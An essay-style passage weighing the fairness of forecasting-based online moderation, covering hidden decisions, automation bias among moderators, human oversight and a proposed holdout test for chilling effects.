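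Suppose Ben had never posted in the Mill Road forum, but people with a similar history had been rude there. A system that predicts his behavior from theirs might never show him the forum. He couldn't dispute a decision he didn't know about or show that he would have been polite, so if the system were wrong about him, there would be no record of the mistake.

Paz-Ruza and colleagues argue that the usual alternatives, flagging and removing comments after the fact, often backfire on both platforms and users. Keeping two sides apart is also milder than a ban. This is a fair point about moderation in general but a weak defence of secrecy, because a site could ask a user to read a forum's rules before their first comment instead of hiding the forum from them.

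Schluger and colleagues, who forecast conversations rather than people, take the objection more seriously, and their worries include false alarms that silence people. Their main reply is that sticking with reactive moderation also harms readers and moderators. They conclude only that the alternative deserves study. They don't show that any particular forecaster does more good than harm.

One defense of automated forecasts is that moderators already make their own, as interviews by Schluger and colleagues suggest. Four of the nine administrators judged the risk only from facts about the conversation and the people in it, such as the topic heading, the number of participants, and the participants' experience, identity or usernames. A program that reads only the comments might be fairer. But it would repeat its mistakes across the whole site, while an administrator's mistakes affect only the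 few discussions they see. Schluger and colleagues warn that scaling up an existing practice can have unforeseen consequences.

Nearly all the researchers who build these systems also recommend keeping a person in charge. Tran and colleagues want forecasts to supplement a moderator's judgement. They also want sites to tell users beforehand that they use forecasts, and again when a forecast affects them. Kim and colleagues would let moderators control how much evidence of calm the system needs before it waits. But human supervision works only if the person is willing to disagree with the software. One of the Wikipedia administrators planned to pick the conversations with the highest scores because the scores seemed "somewhat accurate".

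A holdout, a random set of flagged threads that moderators leave alone, can test part of the objection to early intervention. If intervening makes people afraid to speak, those whose threads got an intervention should post less over the following month than those whose threads were left alone. The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, not just the people whose threads stayed civil, because intervening changes which threads stay civil. A forum that counted only attacks would miss any drop in posting. The test can't settle whether it is fair to interrupt one person because of what another might do, even if the person interrupted keeps posting.
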